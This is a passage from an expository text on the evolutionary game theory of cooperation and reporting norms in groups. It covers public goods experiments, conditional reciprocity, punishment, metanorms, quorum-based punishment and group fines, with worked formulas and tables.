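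Olson's argument depends on a tiny marginal per capita return (MPCR), which few experiments have used. Isaac and colleagues set it at 0.03 in seven of their experiments, all with groups of 40, and contributions started lower and fell much faster than at 0.30 or 0.75. Weimann and colleagues tested similarly low values in larger groups by linking laboratories in four German cities. Participants received €1.20 in each of ten rounds and decided how much to contribute.

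| Group size | MPCR | Factor by which full cooperation multiplies everyone's money | Average contribution | Contribution in round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | 2 | 26.9% | 12.6% |
| 60 | 0.02 | 1.2 | 11.1% | 2.8% |
| 60 | 0.04 | 2.4 | 20.2% | 7.5% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 2 | 13.4% | 3.7% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 4 | 22.8% | 7.7% |

At a marginal per capita return (MPCR) of 0.02, a participant who contributed the whole €1.20 got 2.4 cents of it back, yet groups of 100 still contributed 13.4 per cent on average. Contributions were much higher at an MPCR of 0.04, although participants still got back only 4 per cent of what they put in. Weimann and colleagues suggest that people contribute more when it is more obvious that the whole group would gain. They measure this by how far the MPCR is above 1/N, where N is the group size. At an MPCR of 1/N, full cooperation would just return everyone's money.

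These results contradict the claim that large groups with a very small MPCR contribute almost nothing, but they conflict less with the replicator equation, which predicts that contributions fall towards zero in all five rows. Contributions were falling in all five, and by the last round the large groups put less than 8 per cent of their money into the public good.

Beyond a hundred players, group size seems to have little effect on contributions. *Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games* (Pereda, Tamarit and colleagues, 2019) reports a 14-day game with one decision a day, played in groups of 100 and 1,000. The multiplier was 10 in both, so the MPCR fell from 0.1 to 0.01. Average contributions were indistinguishable, which again suggests that people consider the group's potential gain more than their own return.

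Outside the laboratory, benefits often level off, because a group needs only so many contributions. Barcelo and Capraro cite a field study of households that monitored the Wolong Nature Reserve in China, in which households in mid-sized groups put in the most effort. *Group Size Effect on Cooperation in One-Shot Social Dilemmas II* (Capraro and Barcelo, 2015) likewise reports that cooperation was highest in mid-sized groups in a laboratory game with a benefit that levels off.

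*Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games* (Pereda, Capraro and Sánchez, 2019) did not find this peak when the same people played in groups of different sizes. Each contributor gave up 10 points and added 5 to everyone's score, but the benefit stopped growing once the group had 10 contributors in one version or 20 in the other. Among the 107 people who finished, about half never contributed and about a tenth always did. The odds of contributing were about 1.8 times as high in groups of 40 as in groups of 5. Whether the benefit stopped growing at 10 or 20 contributors made no detectable difference.

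A decline in generosity over time could also explain the results, because every participant started in a group of 40 and moved to smaller groups over eight sessions, two weeks apart. Participants learned nothing about others' choices until the end, so disappointment with their groups can't have caused such a decline, but fading interest could have.

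## Agents who report only while others do

The agents in the games so far met only once. Many teams work together for longer, so their members can respond to what the others did before. An agent who reports only while its colleagues do gives them a reason to keep reporting, because they would lose its future reports if they stopped. Biologists call this reciprocity. In *The Evolution of Reciprocity in Sizable Groups* (1988), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson asked whether it can work in groups larger than two.

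In the model, the same group plays a linear public goods game repeatedly. In each round, a report costs the reporter c and produces a total benefit B, which the N members share equally. B is larger than c but B/N is smaller than c, so each member does better in a single round by staying silent. Another round follows with probability w, so play lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. Some agents never report. The rest are conditional reporters, who report in the first round and continue only if at least a set number of the other members reported in the previous round.

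In a pair, an agent who stops reporting because its partner went silent hurts only that partner. In a larger group, stopping takes B/N from each other member, so the agent can't withhold the benefit from only the silent one. If one member of a group of ten goes silent and a second stops in response, the second agent's silence hurts nine members, eight of whom had reported. Those eight now have two silent members in their group instead of one, which may lead them to stop too.

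### The strictest rule

Suppose conditional agents continue only if all the others reported. If everyone follows this rule, each agent earns B − c per round, or (B − c)/(1 − w) over the whole of play. A silent agent in such a group collects B/N from each of the other N − 1 members in the first round and nothing afterwards. The norm is therefore stable if

(B − c)/(1 − w) > B(N − 1)/N

Group size matters little here, because a lone silent agent always earns less than B. With B = 2, c = 1 and w = 0.9, a follower earns 10, while a lone silent agent earns 1.33 in a group of three and 1.93 in a group of thirty.

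Getting the norm started is much harder. A follower always loses c − B/N in the first round compared with staying silent. Only if all N − 1 colleagues are followers too does she gain B − c in every later round, which is worth w(B − c)/(1 − w) on average. With a share x of followers in the population,

g(x) = x^(N−1) · w(B − c)/(1 − w) − (c − B/N)

The gains have the same pattern as in the one-round game where every member must report, so there is a single tipping point, at

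x* = [(c − B/N)(1 − w)/(w(B − c))]^(1/(N−1))

The table gives this entry share for B = 2 and c = 1. In the last column, each report is instead worth 2/3 to every member, regardless of group size.

| Group size | 10 rounds on average (w = 0.9) | 100 rounds on average (w = 0.99) | 10 rounds, benefit per member fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| 30 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

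Neither longer play nor a larger total benefit helps large groups very much, because the chance that all of a follower's colleagues also follow the rule is the population's share of followers raised to the power N − 1. Even when 76 per cent of the population follows the rule, only 9 per cent of followers in groups of ten have nine colleagues who follow it.

A lone follower's strategy could still spread through a finite population by chance. Kurokawa and Ihara derived that it is more likely to take over than a neutral strategy if the later gains are more than N(N + 1)/2 times the first-round loss, where N is the group size. With ten rounds on average, the gains are 27 times the loss in groups of three, above the threshold of 6, but only 11 times the loss in groups of ten, where the threshold is 55. Groups of ten would have to play more than 45 rounds on average to meet the condition.

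Mistakes are also a problem, because one accidental silence ends all reporting for good. If each member forgets to report 1 per cent of the time, the first lapse comes after about 34 rounds on average in a group of three, 10 in a group of ten and 4 in a group of thirty.

### Tolerating some silence

Conditional agents could keep reporting even when a few group members stay silent. Followers then need fewer other followers in their group, so the norm starts more easily. But once a group has enough reporters to sustain reporting, its other members do better by staying silent, as in the one-round threshold game. The next table shows the result for groups of ten with B = 2, c = 1 and an average of 100 rounds.

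| Others who must have reported | Entry share | Share of followers once established | Groups that keep reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 9 | 0.59 | 1 | 100% |
| 8 of 9 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 73% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 37% |
| 6 of 9 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 9% |
| 5 of 9 | none | 0 | none |

If agents require six others to report instead of nine, the entry share falls from 59 to 35 per cent, but nine out of ten groups stop reporting after the first round. If they require only five, a group with six reporters can continue. Each reporter then gets 1.2 points per round and gives up 1, and the difference is too small to make up for the first-round losses and the free riding.

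### When followers meet each other

A rare strategy can also get started if its followers meet each other more often than they would by chance, which is called assortment. Let r be the chance that a follower's colleague is also a follower when the strategy is rare. If groups form at random, r is close to zero. In biology, assortment usually comes from kinship, because relatives tend to inherit the same strategy. In that case r is their relatedness, which is one half for full siblings.

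Boyd and Richerson assumed that each colleague has the same chance r of being a follower, independently of the others. All N − 1 colleagues are then followers with probability r^(N−1), so the earlier calculation applies with r in place of x. For the strictest rule, r must exceed the entry share already given for each group size. With ten rounds on average, siblings could start the norm in groups of three but not in groups of ten. In general, according to Henrich and Boyd (2001), selection is unlikely to favour cooperation in groups of more than about ten unless relatedness is very high.

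Boyd later found the assumption too pessimistic. Relatives tend to be grouped together, so if one colleague is a follower, the next is more likely to be one too. Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente (2014), in *Hunter–Gatherer population structure and the evolution of contingent cooperation*, modelled foragers who live in small bands within a larger language group that exchanges few members with other such groups. By their formula, when followers are rare and relatedness is 0.07, a follower in a band of ten has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of having at least seven followers among the other nine. If colleagues were independent, the chance would be about 1 in 4 million.

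That is a large correction to a very small number, and strict rules still have difficulty spreading from rarity. Genetic estimates of relatedness among foragers range from about 0.01 to 0.07. Boyd and colleagues found that in bands of ten, a rule requiring three cooperators could spread from rarity at fairly low relatedness if there were more than a hundred interactions. A rule requiring eight could spread only if relatedness was at or above the top of the forager range, and in bands of forty, a rule requiring 80 per cent to cooperate had no plausible way to become established. The tolerant rules that did spread usually stabilised with cooperators in the minority, as in the table above.

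For large groups, Schonmann and Boyd (2016), in *A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups*, reduced the problem to a formula. Let θ be the fraction of the group that must cooperate, L a follower's first-round loss, and G the gain per round to a follower in a group with just enough cooperators. If groups with more cooperators can grow or send out more members, a rare conditional strategy spreads when the number of rounds exceeds

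(L/G) · [(1 − θ)^(−(1/r − 1)) − 1]

The number of rounds needed no longer depends on group size, but it rises steeply with the fraction of the group that the rule requires. If L equals G and r is 0.07, a rule requiring a tenth of the group needs 3 rounds, one requiring a quarter needs 45, and one requiring four fifths needs nearly two billion. If r is 0.01, even a rule requiring a tenth needs about 34,000 rounds.

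However, G must be positive, which in the linear game means θB > c. A rule that requires only a tenth of the group to report is therefore worthwhile only if B is more than ten times c. With B = 2 and c = 1, at least half the members of a large group would have to report, and a norm that requires so many reporters can't get started. Crowding can also cancel the advantage. If successful groups have no room to grow and few members leave them, followers compete mainly with the colleagues they have helped, and the strategy dies out.

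### Starting again after a failure

A different kind of rule deals with mistakes without tolerating permanent silence. All-or-none agents report after a round in which everyone or no one reported, and stay silent after any other round. If one of them forgets to report, everyone stays silent in the next round and reports again in the round after. For pairs, this rule has long been known as win-stay, lose-shift.

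In *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas*, Pinheiro, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2014) let this rule compete with every other possible response to the previous round's number of contributors. In groups of ten, that makes 4,096 strategies in all. Agents acted by mistake 5 per cent of the time. In groups of every size from two to ten, evolution favoured cooperating after unanimous cooperation and after unanimous defection. When agents made mistakes more than about one time in ten, the successful rules also treated nearly unanimous rounds as unanimous.

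The norm is stable because a member who skips one report gains c − B/N in that round but loses B − c in the next, when no one reports. In long games, skipping therefore leaves the member worse off if B > 2cN/(N + 1), so B = 2c is enough for groups of any size.

Starting the norm is harder than under the strictest rule, though. Permanently silent agents receive a fresh round of reports every second round, because all-or-none agents try again after each unanimous silence. Comparing the two strategies' payoffs gives an entry share of

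x* = [(c − B/N)/(w(B − c))]^(1/(N−1))

With B = 2, c = 1 and w = 0.99, this is 0.58 for groups of three, 0.98 for groups of ten and 0.998 for groups of thirty, and longer play barely lowers these values.

Pinheiro and colleagues got their more encouraging results with a much larger benefit. They raised the total benefit in proportion to group size, so that each contribution returned 85 per cent of its cost to every member. The entry share is then about 0.32 in groups of three and 0.65 in groups of ten. Their finding applies to reports that protect every member fully, and it provides little evidence about benefits that members divide.

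Hilbe, Wu and colleagues (2015) tested the divided case in *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games*, setting the total benefit at 2.4 times the cost for every group size. Their simulated populations spent more than 20 per cent of the time close to the all-or-none rule in groups of up to four, and 12 per cent in groups of seven, which is still far above the 1 per cent expected by chance. Average payoffs fell as groups grew, because permanent silence and other selfish rules became more common.

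### Graded responses

The conditional agents described so far either report or stop reporting. Takezawa, in *Revisiting 'The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups'*, calls Boyd and Richerson's conclusion premature because their agents also make an all-or-nothing choice. If agents instead continuously adjust their contributions to match the average of the others', the basin of attraction changes significantly.

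An exact theory exists for a large family of graded rules called zero-determinant strategies. William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered that a player using one in a repeated two-player game can force a linear relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does. Hilbe and colleagues studied these strategies in groups. One example is proportional tit-for-tat, in which an agent reports with a probability equal to the fraction of its colleagues who reported in the previous round. Its long-run payoff always equals the average of the others' payoffs.

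Generous versions forgive a little more. Suppose that whenever a generous agent's payoff falls short of the full-cooperation payoff by some amount, the others' average falls short by only a fraction s of that amount. Let one agent deviate in a group of generous ones, and let R be the resulting shortfall of each generous agent. The others' average, as seen by any generous agent, covers the deviator and N − 2 generous colleagues, so the deviator's own shortfall must be

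[(N − 1)s − (N − 2)] · R

At s = 0.8, this is 0.4R in a group of four, so a permanently silent agent loses by deviating. In a group of eight it is −0.4R, so the silent agent earns more than under full cooperation. A group resists silence only if s exceeds 1 − 1/(N − 1), which is 0.89 for ten members and 0.97 for thirty, so larger groups must forgive less.

Simulations with B = 2 and c = 1 were consistent with this. In groups of four, agents using proportional tit-for-tat or extortionate rules, which always earn their users at least the group's average, could drift into a silent population and allow generous agents to spread. Unconditional cooperators later drifted in among the generous agents, which allowed silent agents to spread again and restarted the cycle. In groups of eight, only silent and extortionate agents spread.

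A fixed return per member doesn't solve this problem for generous rules. Chen, Wu and Wang (2021), in *Evolutionary dynamics of zero-determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer games*, kept each contribution's return at 75 per cent of its cost and matched generous agents against permanent defectors. In groups of two, three and five, the generous agents won once the population was large enough. In groups of ten, they lost at every population size from 10 to 1,000. Their rule had an s of about 0.91, just enough to satisfy the stability condition in groups of ten, so they probably lost because of mistakes or the difficulty of getting started. A graded response therefore doesn't easily solve the entry problem in large groups, though these simulations don't test Takezawa's continuously adjusted contributions.

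### Longer memories

All these agents remember only one round. Stewart and Plotkin (2016), in *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation*, asked what happens if they remember more. They estimated how likely a randomly drawn cooperative strategy is to withstand every invader that would end cooperation, and compared this with the equivalent probability for strategies that sustain defection. Larger groups made defection relatively more robust, while longer memories did the same for cooperation. An agent with a longer memory can respond more effectively to a rare deviation. This helps to deter occasional silence among reporters, but adds little among silent agents, who already withhold everything.

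Memory length could also evolve in their simulations, which used ten agents and a benefit of only 1.2 times the cost. When the agents met in pairs, memories lengthened, cooperation replaced defection and average payoffs rose five- to tenfold. When all ten played in one group, memory reached only two rounds in 50,000 generations, and defection stayed more common than cooperation.

The second result is partly due to the small population, because silent agents have the advantage when everyone plays in one group, as in the stag hunt. Stewart and Plotkin show that some cooperative strategies withstand invasion in groups of any size, provided the population is much larger than the group. But these strategies make up a smaller share of all possible strategies as groups grow, so they evolve less often.

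Researchers disagree about whether memory helps even in pairs. *Super-additive cooperation* reports studies of a two-player game in which letting strategies depend on more and more past rounds undermined cooperation, which rarely exceeded 50 per cent even in favourable conditions. People may not use long memories anyway. In *Three is a crowd in iterated prisoner's dilemmas*, an experiment with groups of two to five, players responded to the previous round, but earlier rounds had no significant effect. Unlike in larger groups, cooperation in pairs recovered after an initial decline.

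People in large groups do better when they can respond to particular members. In *Think global, act local* (Hauser, Hendriks and colleagues, 2016), groups averaging 39 people played a public goods game, and after each round every player also played a prisoner's dilemma with two neighbours. Players cooperated less with neighbours who had contributed little to the group, and low contributors gave more after both neighbours had defected against them.

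## Punishing those who stay silent

When a conditional reporter goes silent in response to one silent colleague, every member of the group loses. A sanction that hurts only the offender avoids this problem, and a report can be such a sanction if the offender loses something each time a colleague makes one. The earlier games included only the witnesses, but in most teams any member can act unsafely or see others do so. A norm of mutual reporting therefore requires members both to act safely and to report those who do not.

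### Four strategies

Suppose each of N members chooses whether to act safely and whether to report unsafe colleagues. An unsafe act raises the offender's payoff by t, lowers every other member's by h, and is visible to everyone. Each report lowers the reporter's payoff by c and the offender's by p, and the losses from several reports add up. In this model, reports are useful only as a deterrent.

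The two choices give four strategies. Safe reporters act safely and report others, as the norm requires. Safe silent agents act safely but don't report, hypocrites act unsafely but report others, and unsafe silent agents do neither. The table shows how each of the other three strategies does as a rare invader among safe reporters, with N = 10, t = 6, p = 2 and c = 1. In the last column, agents who mean to act safely fail to do so 1 per cent of the time.

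| Rare invader | Payoff relative to safe reporters, no mistakes | In the example | With 1 per cent mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe silent agent | 0 | 0 | +0.09 |
| Unsafe silent agent | t − (N − 1)p | −12 | −11.79 |
| Hypocrite | t − (N − 1)p | −12 | −11.88 |

Both kinds of violator gain 6 points but lose 18 because all nine colleagues report them. Violators can't invade as long as (N − 1)p exceeds t, and this condition is easier to meet in larger groups.

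If nobody makes mistakes, a safe silent agent earns as much as a safe reporter, because there is nothing to report. This is true however many silent agents are in the group, so every comparison in Broom and colleagues' test is a tie and safe reporting is not an ESS. Selection does not remove the silent agents, and chance can raise their share.

That drift weakens the deterrent. If a share x of a safe population reports, a violator loses (N − 1)px on average, so violators come out ahead once x falls below t/((N − 1)p). With the numbers above, that threshold is 75 per cent in groups of five, 33 per cent in groups of ten and 10 per cent in groups of thirty. Below it, unsafe agents spread until everyone is unsafe and silent, and the population stays there. In groups of ten, a lone safe reporter would give up 6 points and lose another 9 by reporting. If h is 1, everyone ends up with −3 points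 instead of 0.

### The price of other people's mistakes

Occasional slips turn the tie into a disadvantage for reporters. If each colleague slips with probability e, a reporter expects to make (N − 1)e reports and loses c on each. A safe silent agent loses nothing and gets the same protection. With the example's values, the difference is 0.02 points in groups of three, 0.09 in groups of ten and 0.29 in groups of thirty. Economists and biologists call the safe silent agent a second-order free rider, because it does its share of the original task but leaves enforcement to others. Henrich and Boyd obtain nearly the same difference in their model of punishment, where it is N times the error rate times the punisher's loss per punishment.

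The difference need not grow with the group if agents report only some of the slips they see. In a group of thirty, a violator facing 29 possible reporters has nothing to gain even if each reports only slightly more than a tenth of the time. If reporters do only as much as deterrence requires, each loses about ect/p, or 0.03 points, in any group large enough to deter violators. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, simulated punishers of this kind and found that punishing only occasionally sharply reduces what they lose as groups grow.

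Even without that saving, enforcement is easier to maintain than safe behaviour. An agent who acts safely gives up t whether violations are common or rare, while an agent who reports gives up less as violations become rare. *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) bases its explanation of human punishment on this asymmetry. A weak force that favours punishers, such as competition between groups, can therefore maintain punishment where it could not maintain unenforced cooperation. Within a group, however, staying silent still has a slightly higher payoff than reporting.

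### Metanorms

One remedy is to punish those who stay silent as well. Axelrod (1986), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms*, simulated 20 agents who each had four chances per generation to defect, which earned the defector 3 points and took 1 from everyone else. Before each chance, the agent learned the probability that any given other agent would see it defect, and it defected only if that probability was no higher than its "boldness". Agents who saw a defection punished it with a probability equal to their "vengefulness". Each punishment took 9 points from the defector and 2 from the punisher. More successful agents left more copies, with occasional mutations.

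At first boldness fell, because many agents were vengeful. Because agents gained nothing from punishing others, vengefulness then fell too, which allowed boldness to rise again. After 100 generations, two of the five runs had high boldness and almost no vengefulness, two had little of either, and one had a partly established norm.

Axelrod then let agents punish anyone who saw a defection and did nothing. As before, the punished agent lost 9 points and the punisher lost 2. This rule, which Axelrod called a metanorm, gave witnesses a selfish reason to punish defectors. In all five runs, vengefulness rose to very high levels and drove boldness down.

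A metanorm needs at least three agents, because in a pair no third party can punish the offender's only witness for staying silent. In a group of N, a witness who stays silent about one slip saves c but loses p to each of the other N − 2 witnesses, so reporting is the better choice if (N − 2)p exceeds c. In the four-strategy example, a silent witness loses 2 points to save 1 in groups of three, and loses 16 to save 1 in groups of ten.

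Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt Axelrod's model and ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations. The norm was almost always in place after 100 generations, as Axelrod had found, but it usually collapsed in the long run. Their mathematical version of the model has two stable states, one in which nobody is vengeful and everyone defects, and another in which everyone is fully vengeful and boldness is 4/169, or about 2.4 per cent.

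The second state is fragile because its agents defect only when they are very unlikely to have witnesses, and colleagues have the same small chance of seeing a witness stay silent. A witness who ignores a defection saves 2 points and, by a rough calculation from the model's payoffs, expects to lose only about 2.6. If boldness falls slightly further, staying silent has the higher expected payoff. There are also long periods when nobody defects. Vengefulness then doesn't affect payoffs, so it drifts, as reporting does in the four-strategy game, and by the time someone defects, too few punishers may be left.

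When Galan and Izquierdo cut both the penalty for silence and the punisher's own loss to a tenth, the norm quickly collapsed, because the expected loss from staying silent was now far below the 2 points an agent saved by it. They consider these smaller values more realistic, because people who grumble at a latecomer seldom grumble at those who failed to complain. When they instead raised the reward for defecting from 3 to 10 points, the norm survived in nearly all runs. Agents now defected in riskier situations, so a silent witness was more likely to get caught. A reporting norm may therefore need some violations, real or staged, so that people keep enforcing it.

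The method of copying also matters, since collapse became almost certain under an alternative that repeatedly picks two agents at random and copies the more successful one. Any success also depends on agents punishing silence as readily as they punish violations. If the two tendencies can change separately, an agent can stop punishing the silent, and once enough agents have done so, others can safely stop punishing violators. Axelrod recognised this weakness and guessed that anger at violators and anger at those who stay silent go together in people, but he had no data to test this.

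### Rules that can enforce anything

Punishing silent witnesses also burdens the punisher, so members can free-ride by leaving it to others. Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, solved this problem with "moralists", who punish anyone who breaks the norm, anyone who fails to punish a norm-breaker, anyone who fails to punish that non-punisher, and so on. Such a population is stable if being punished is worse than obeying the norm and doing one's share of the punishing.

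In the four-strategy example, a disobedient agent in a group of ten loses 18 points, so moralists can enforce any act that takes fewer than 18 points from the agent who performs it. This condition doesn't depend on whether the act benefits the group, so moralists can stabilise a useless or harmful custom as easily as a useful one, which is what "anything else" in the title refers to.

The most important case for reporting is the opposite norm, "never report a colleague". If everyone else punishes informers and those who tolerate informers, a lone reporter loses 18 points on top of the points lost by making the report, and the code of silence is stable. The same agents with the same penalties could equally sustain mutual reporting. Axelrod illustrated metanorms with a 1930 lynching in Texas, where a man in the crowd called the mob's fire a shame and someone knocked him down with a bottle,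 breaking several of his teeth.

A metanorm can also protect the powerful more than the weak. Axelrod simulated two groups in which agents could harm and punish only members of the other group, but could metapunish only members of their own. One group had 20 members, who each lost 3 points when punished, and the other had 10 members, who each lost 9. With metanorms, the stronger group could keep the weaker one from defecting more easily than the weaker group could restrain the stronger. Without metanorms, members of both groups left punishment to others and defected freely.

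Henrich and Boyd object that the endless chain of punishments seems like a mathematical trick, since people hardly punish someone for failing to punish someone who failed to punish. They replace it with a finite chain and a tendency to copy whatever most people do. Let α be the weight that people give to copying the majority, with the rest going to copying the successful. If nobody punishes, α must exceed one half to keep cooperation common, and at that strength no new practice could ever spread. To keep punishment common, α need only exceed roughly

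ec/p

which is 0.5 per cent in the example. Punishment of silent witnesses requires even less conformity, because someone must first slip and a witness must then fail to respond. At a high enough level, even very weak conformity outweighs the saving from not punishing. Stable punishment at that level then makes punishment pay at the level below, and so on down to the original norm.

When most agents are silent, conformity sustains silence just as well as it sustains reporting when most report, so it can't start a reporting norm. Conscience has the same limit in the model in *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize* (Odouard, Smirnova and Edelman, 2021), where agents internalise a tendency to cooperate even when nobody is watching, but only while most of the community cooperates. Henrich and Boyd suggest that a cooperative norm first becomes stable in one group and then spreads because groups that have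 it do better. Competition between groups could also remove harmful norms, but nothing in the theory favours reporting over a code of silence within a single group.

### Waiting for a quorum

A lone punisher in a population of violators faces many offenders and no allies. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles argue in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (2010) that people avoid this by finding out who else is willing to punish before they act. Anthropologists describe punishment in small societies as collective, following gossip and broad agreement that the target deserves it.

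In the model, groups of 18 form at random and stay together for 25 periods on average. A member who cooperates loses c and creates a benefit b that all members share equally.

1. Punishers pay a cost q to signal that they are willing to punish.
2. If at least τ other members have signalled, punishers cooperate. Otherwise they defect. Nonpunishers defect in either case.
3. If there is a quorum, the punishers jointly take p from each defector.

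From then on, nonpunishers who have been punished cooperate to avoid more punishment. Members still fail to cooperate a tenth of the time, so some punishment continues.

With n_p punishers, each one pays

k/n_p^a

for every act of punishment. If a is 1, the total cost is k however many take part. If a is greater than 1, the total falls as more join, which Boyd, Gintis and Bowles consider plausible because an outnumbered target can seldom hurt anyone. In their main case a is 2 and k is 1.5c. A lone punisher then pays 1.5c, while four punishers pay about 0.09c each, or less than 0.4c between them.

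Punishers gain over nonpunishers only in groups with exactly τ + 1 punishers, where losing one would end both punishment and cooperation. The results therefore resemble those of the threshold game. With b = 2c and unrelated members, punishment dies out if τ is below 3. If τ is 3 or more, there are two stable outcomes, a population without punishers and a mixture of punishers and nonpunishers. Raising τ increases the share of punishers in the mixture but also the initial share needed to reach it.

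A lone signaller still loses q, so punishers can't invade a population of unrelated nonpunishers unless cooperation is so valuable that one punisher could gain by disciplining the whole group. Slight assortment can let them invade. With relatedness of 0.07, the figure for foragers that Boyd later used as an upper estimate, punishers with τ between 1 and 3 spread from rarity when b = 4c but not when b = 2c. A quorum of four out of 18 achieves about two thirds of the gains from cooperation that higher quorums could bring.

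The quorum also limits second-order free riding, even when nobody punishes those who stay silent. Suppose some agents cooperate as soon as they see a quorum but never punish. They avoid the first round of punishment, so they earn more than the original nonpunishers and replace them. They do not replace the punishers, whose share stays about the same, because a group that loses a pivotal punisher stops cooperating. Under a reporting norm of this kind, some members end up reporting while the rest only behave well, and nobody has to report alone.

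However, the signal has to be honest. A liar could set off punishment by signalling and then leave the punishing to others, so q must be high enough to make this unprofitable. The advantage of numbers matters even more. Without it (a = 1), punishment becomes stable only when punishers are much more common. The model therefore fits open confrontation better than written reports, which may take each witness the same effort however many colleagues also file one.

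### Retaliation and misdirected punishment

Offenders may retaliate against agents who report them. In the four-strategy game with groups of ten, if every offender takes 3 points from each agent who reports it, an agent loses 4 points per report instead of 1, and the advantage of silence rises from 0.09 to 0.36. A metanorm can outweigh this loss in groups of ten, where a silent witness loses 16 points, but not in groups of three, where the witness loses only 2. Retaliation can also benefit the offender. If reporters leave a member alone once it has retaliated, that member can violate the norm freely while the others continue to behave safely.

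Boyd, Gintis and Bowles answer that it is hard to retaliate against a large group acting together, so they assume that punishing harms the punishers less as their number grows. That answer applies only if the reporters act together. Anonymous reporting would also protect reporters, but colleagues who can't see who reported can't punish those who stayed silent. An organisation that uses a metanorm has to let someone see who reported, even if the offender can't.

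A second objection is that people sometimes punish those who cooperate, which researchers call antisocial punishment. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran a public goods game with comparable groups around the world. In some places people punished only low contributors, while in others they punished high contributors just as much. In some places this cancelled the benefit of allowing punishment. The four-strategy game assumes that agents can report only unsafe acts, which excludes antisocial punishment.

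Coordination may help here too. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles cite experiments in which players could communicate or coordinate their punishment, and punishment often raised the group's average payoff. Requiring a quorum stops one resentful member from punishing a reporter alone, but a majority of violators could still punish the reporter. The quorum model can't show how likely that is, because its punishers target only defectors.

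### What people do when they can punish

The best-known experiment is Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter's *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002). Students played a public goods game in groups of four, for six rounds with punishment and six without. Punishers paid one unit to cut another player's earnings by three. The groups changed every round and no two players met twice, so a punisher could never benefit if the target later contributed more.

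Even so, 84 per cent of players punished someone at least once. In the last round with punishment, 39 per cent contributed everything they had, whereas 59 per cent contributed nothing in the last round without it. People will pay to enforce a norm even when they gain nothing by it, at least for six rounds. That gives them little time to notice that players who contribute but don't punish earn more. According to Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, in experiments where punishment is uncoordinated, the combined losses of punishers and targets often exceed the gains from better cooperation.

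*Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes* (Wu, Balliet and colleagues, 2020) tested whether punishment also works in larger groups. In the second study, 1,132 people played once online in groups of 4, 20 or 40. Each decided whether to keep 20 tokens or contribute them all, and the group shared 1.6 times the total contributed. Some played anonymously. Others knew that members could afterwards spend up to 10 tokens on punishment, at the same one-to-three rate. A third set knew that members would learn who had contributed and then choose partners for another task.

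The threat of punishment multiplied the odds of contributing by 1.70, and the prospect of partner choice multiplied them by 2.28. Wu and colleagues found no significant interaction with group size and concluded that both work in small and large groups. But the threat of punishment multiplied the odds by about 2.8 in groups of 4, and by only about 1.4 in groups of 20 and 1.3 in groups of 40. This decline was not statistically significant (P = 0.11 and 0.08), but the study doesn't rule out that punishment loses much of its effect in larger groups.

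Participants also chose whether to contribute before any punishment took place, so the experiment measured their response to the threat of punishment. Their answers suggest that the threat worked by making them expect others to contribute. That expectation could fade over repeated rounds if members of large groups left the punishing to one another. Neither experiment let players punish anyone for failing to punish.

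## An inspector who fines the group or pays for reports

When members punish one another, each punisher bears a cost and the whole group benefits. An outside inspector can take over some of the punishing. In China's Wolong Nature Reserve, groups of households each monitor a parcel of land, and if the reserve's staff find illegal activity there, every household in the group pays the same fine. This rule should give members a reason to police one another. Chen, Sasaki and Perc (2015) modelled it in *Evolution of public cooperation in a monitored society with implicated punishment*.

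### Fining everyone

The N members play the linear public goods game with a multiplier r below N. Contributing c stands for any behaviour the norm requires, such as working safely. An inspector checks the group with probability p and, if anyone has defected, fines every member F, including those who contributed. The fine also leads each contributor to punish with probability q, taking β from every defector and losing α each time.

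If k of her N − 1 colleagues contribute, an agent who contributes instead of defecting gains

d_k = −c(1 − r/N) + pq[βk − α(N − 1 − k)]

for every k below N − 1, and

d_(N−1) = −c(1 − r/N) + pqβ(N − 1) + pF

The group fine appears only in the last gain because it deters an agent from defecting only when no colleague has defected. If a colleague already has, she faces the same fine whatever she does.

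Universal contribution resists invasion if the last gain is positive:

pF + pqβ(N − 1) > c(1 − r/N)

Universal defection is stable too, because d_0 is always negative. The gains rise with k, so a single tipping point separates the two stable states. In randomly formed groups the fine adds pFx^(N−1) to the average gain, which is very little unless nearly everyone contributes. The table shows the result for groups of five with r = 3, c = 1, F = 1, p = 0.5, q = 0.5, α = 0.3 and β = 1, which are among the values Chen and colleagues used.

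| Rule | Tipping point |
|---|---|
| Group fine, no punishment by members | 0.95 |
| Punishment by members, no fine | 0.54 |
| Both | 0.51 |
| Both, with the fine doubled | 0.49 |
| Both, with every group inspected | 0.38 |
| Both, but only defectors pay the inspector's fine | 0.15 |

Doubling the fine hardly moves the tipping point, but doubling the chance of an inspection lowers it considerably, as Chen and colleagues also found. Contributors punish only after an inspection has found a defector, so more inspections lead to more punishment as well as more fines.

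The last row shows how much the inspector gives up by fining the innocent. If only defectors paid the fine, it would count toward every gain. Each gain would then be 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 even without punishment by members, and contributing would spread from any starting share. A group fine therefore makes sense mainly when the inspector can see that someone has defected but can't tell who.

In a larger group, each contributor gets back less of her own contribution, but a defector faces more possible punishers. With the values above, the tipping point rises from 0.44 in groups of four to 0.53 in groups of six, then falls to 0.47 in groups of ten and 0.33 in groups of thirty. Chen and colleagues conclude that mid-sized groups are the worst for cooperation, whereas the field study of the Chinese reserve found them the best. They suggest the field data covered too narrow a range of group sizes to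 show both effects.

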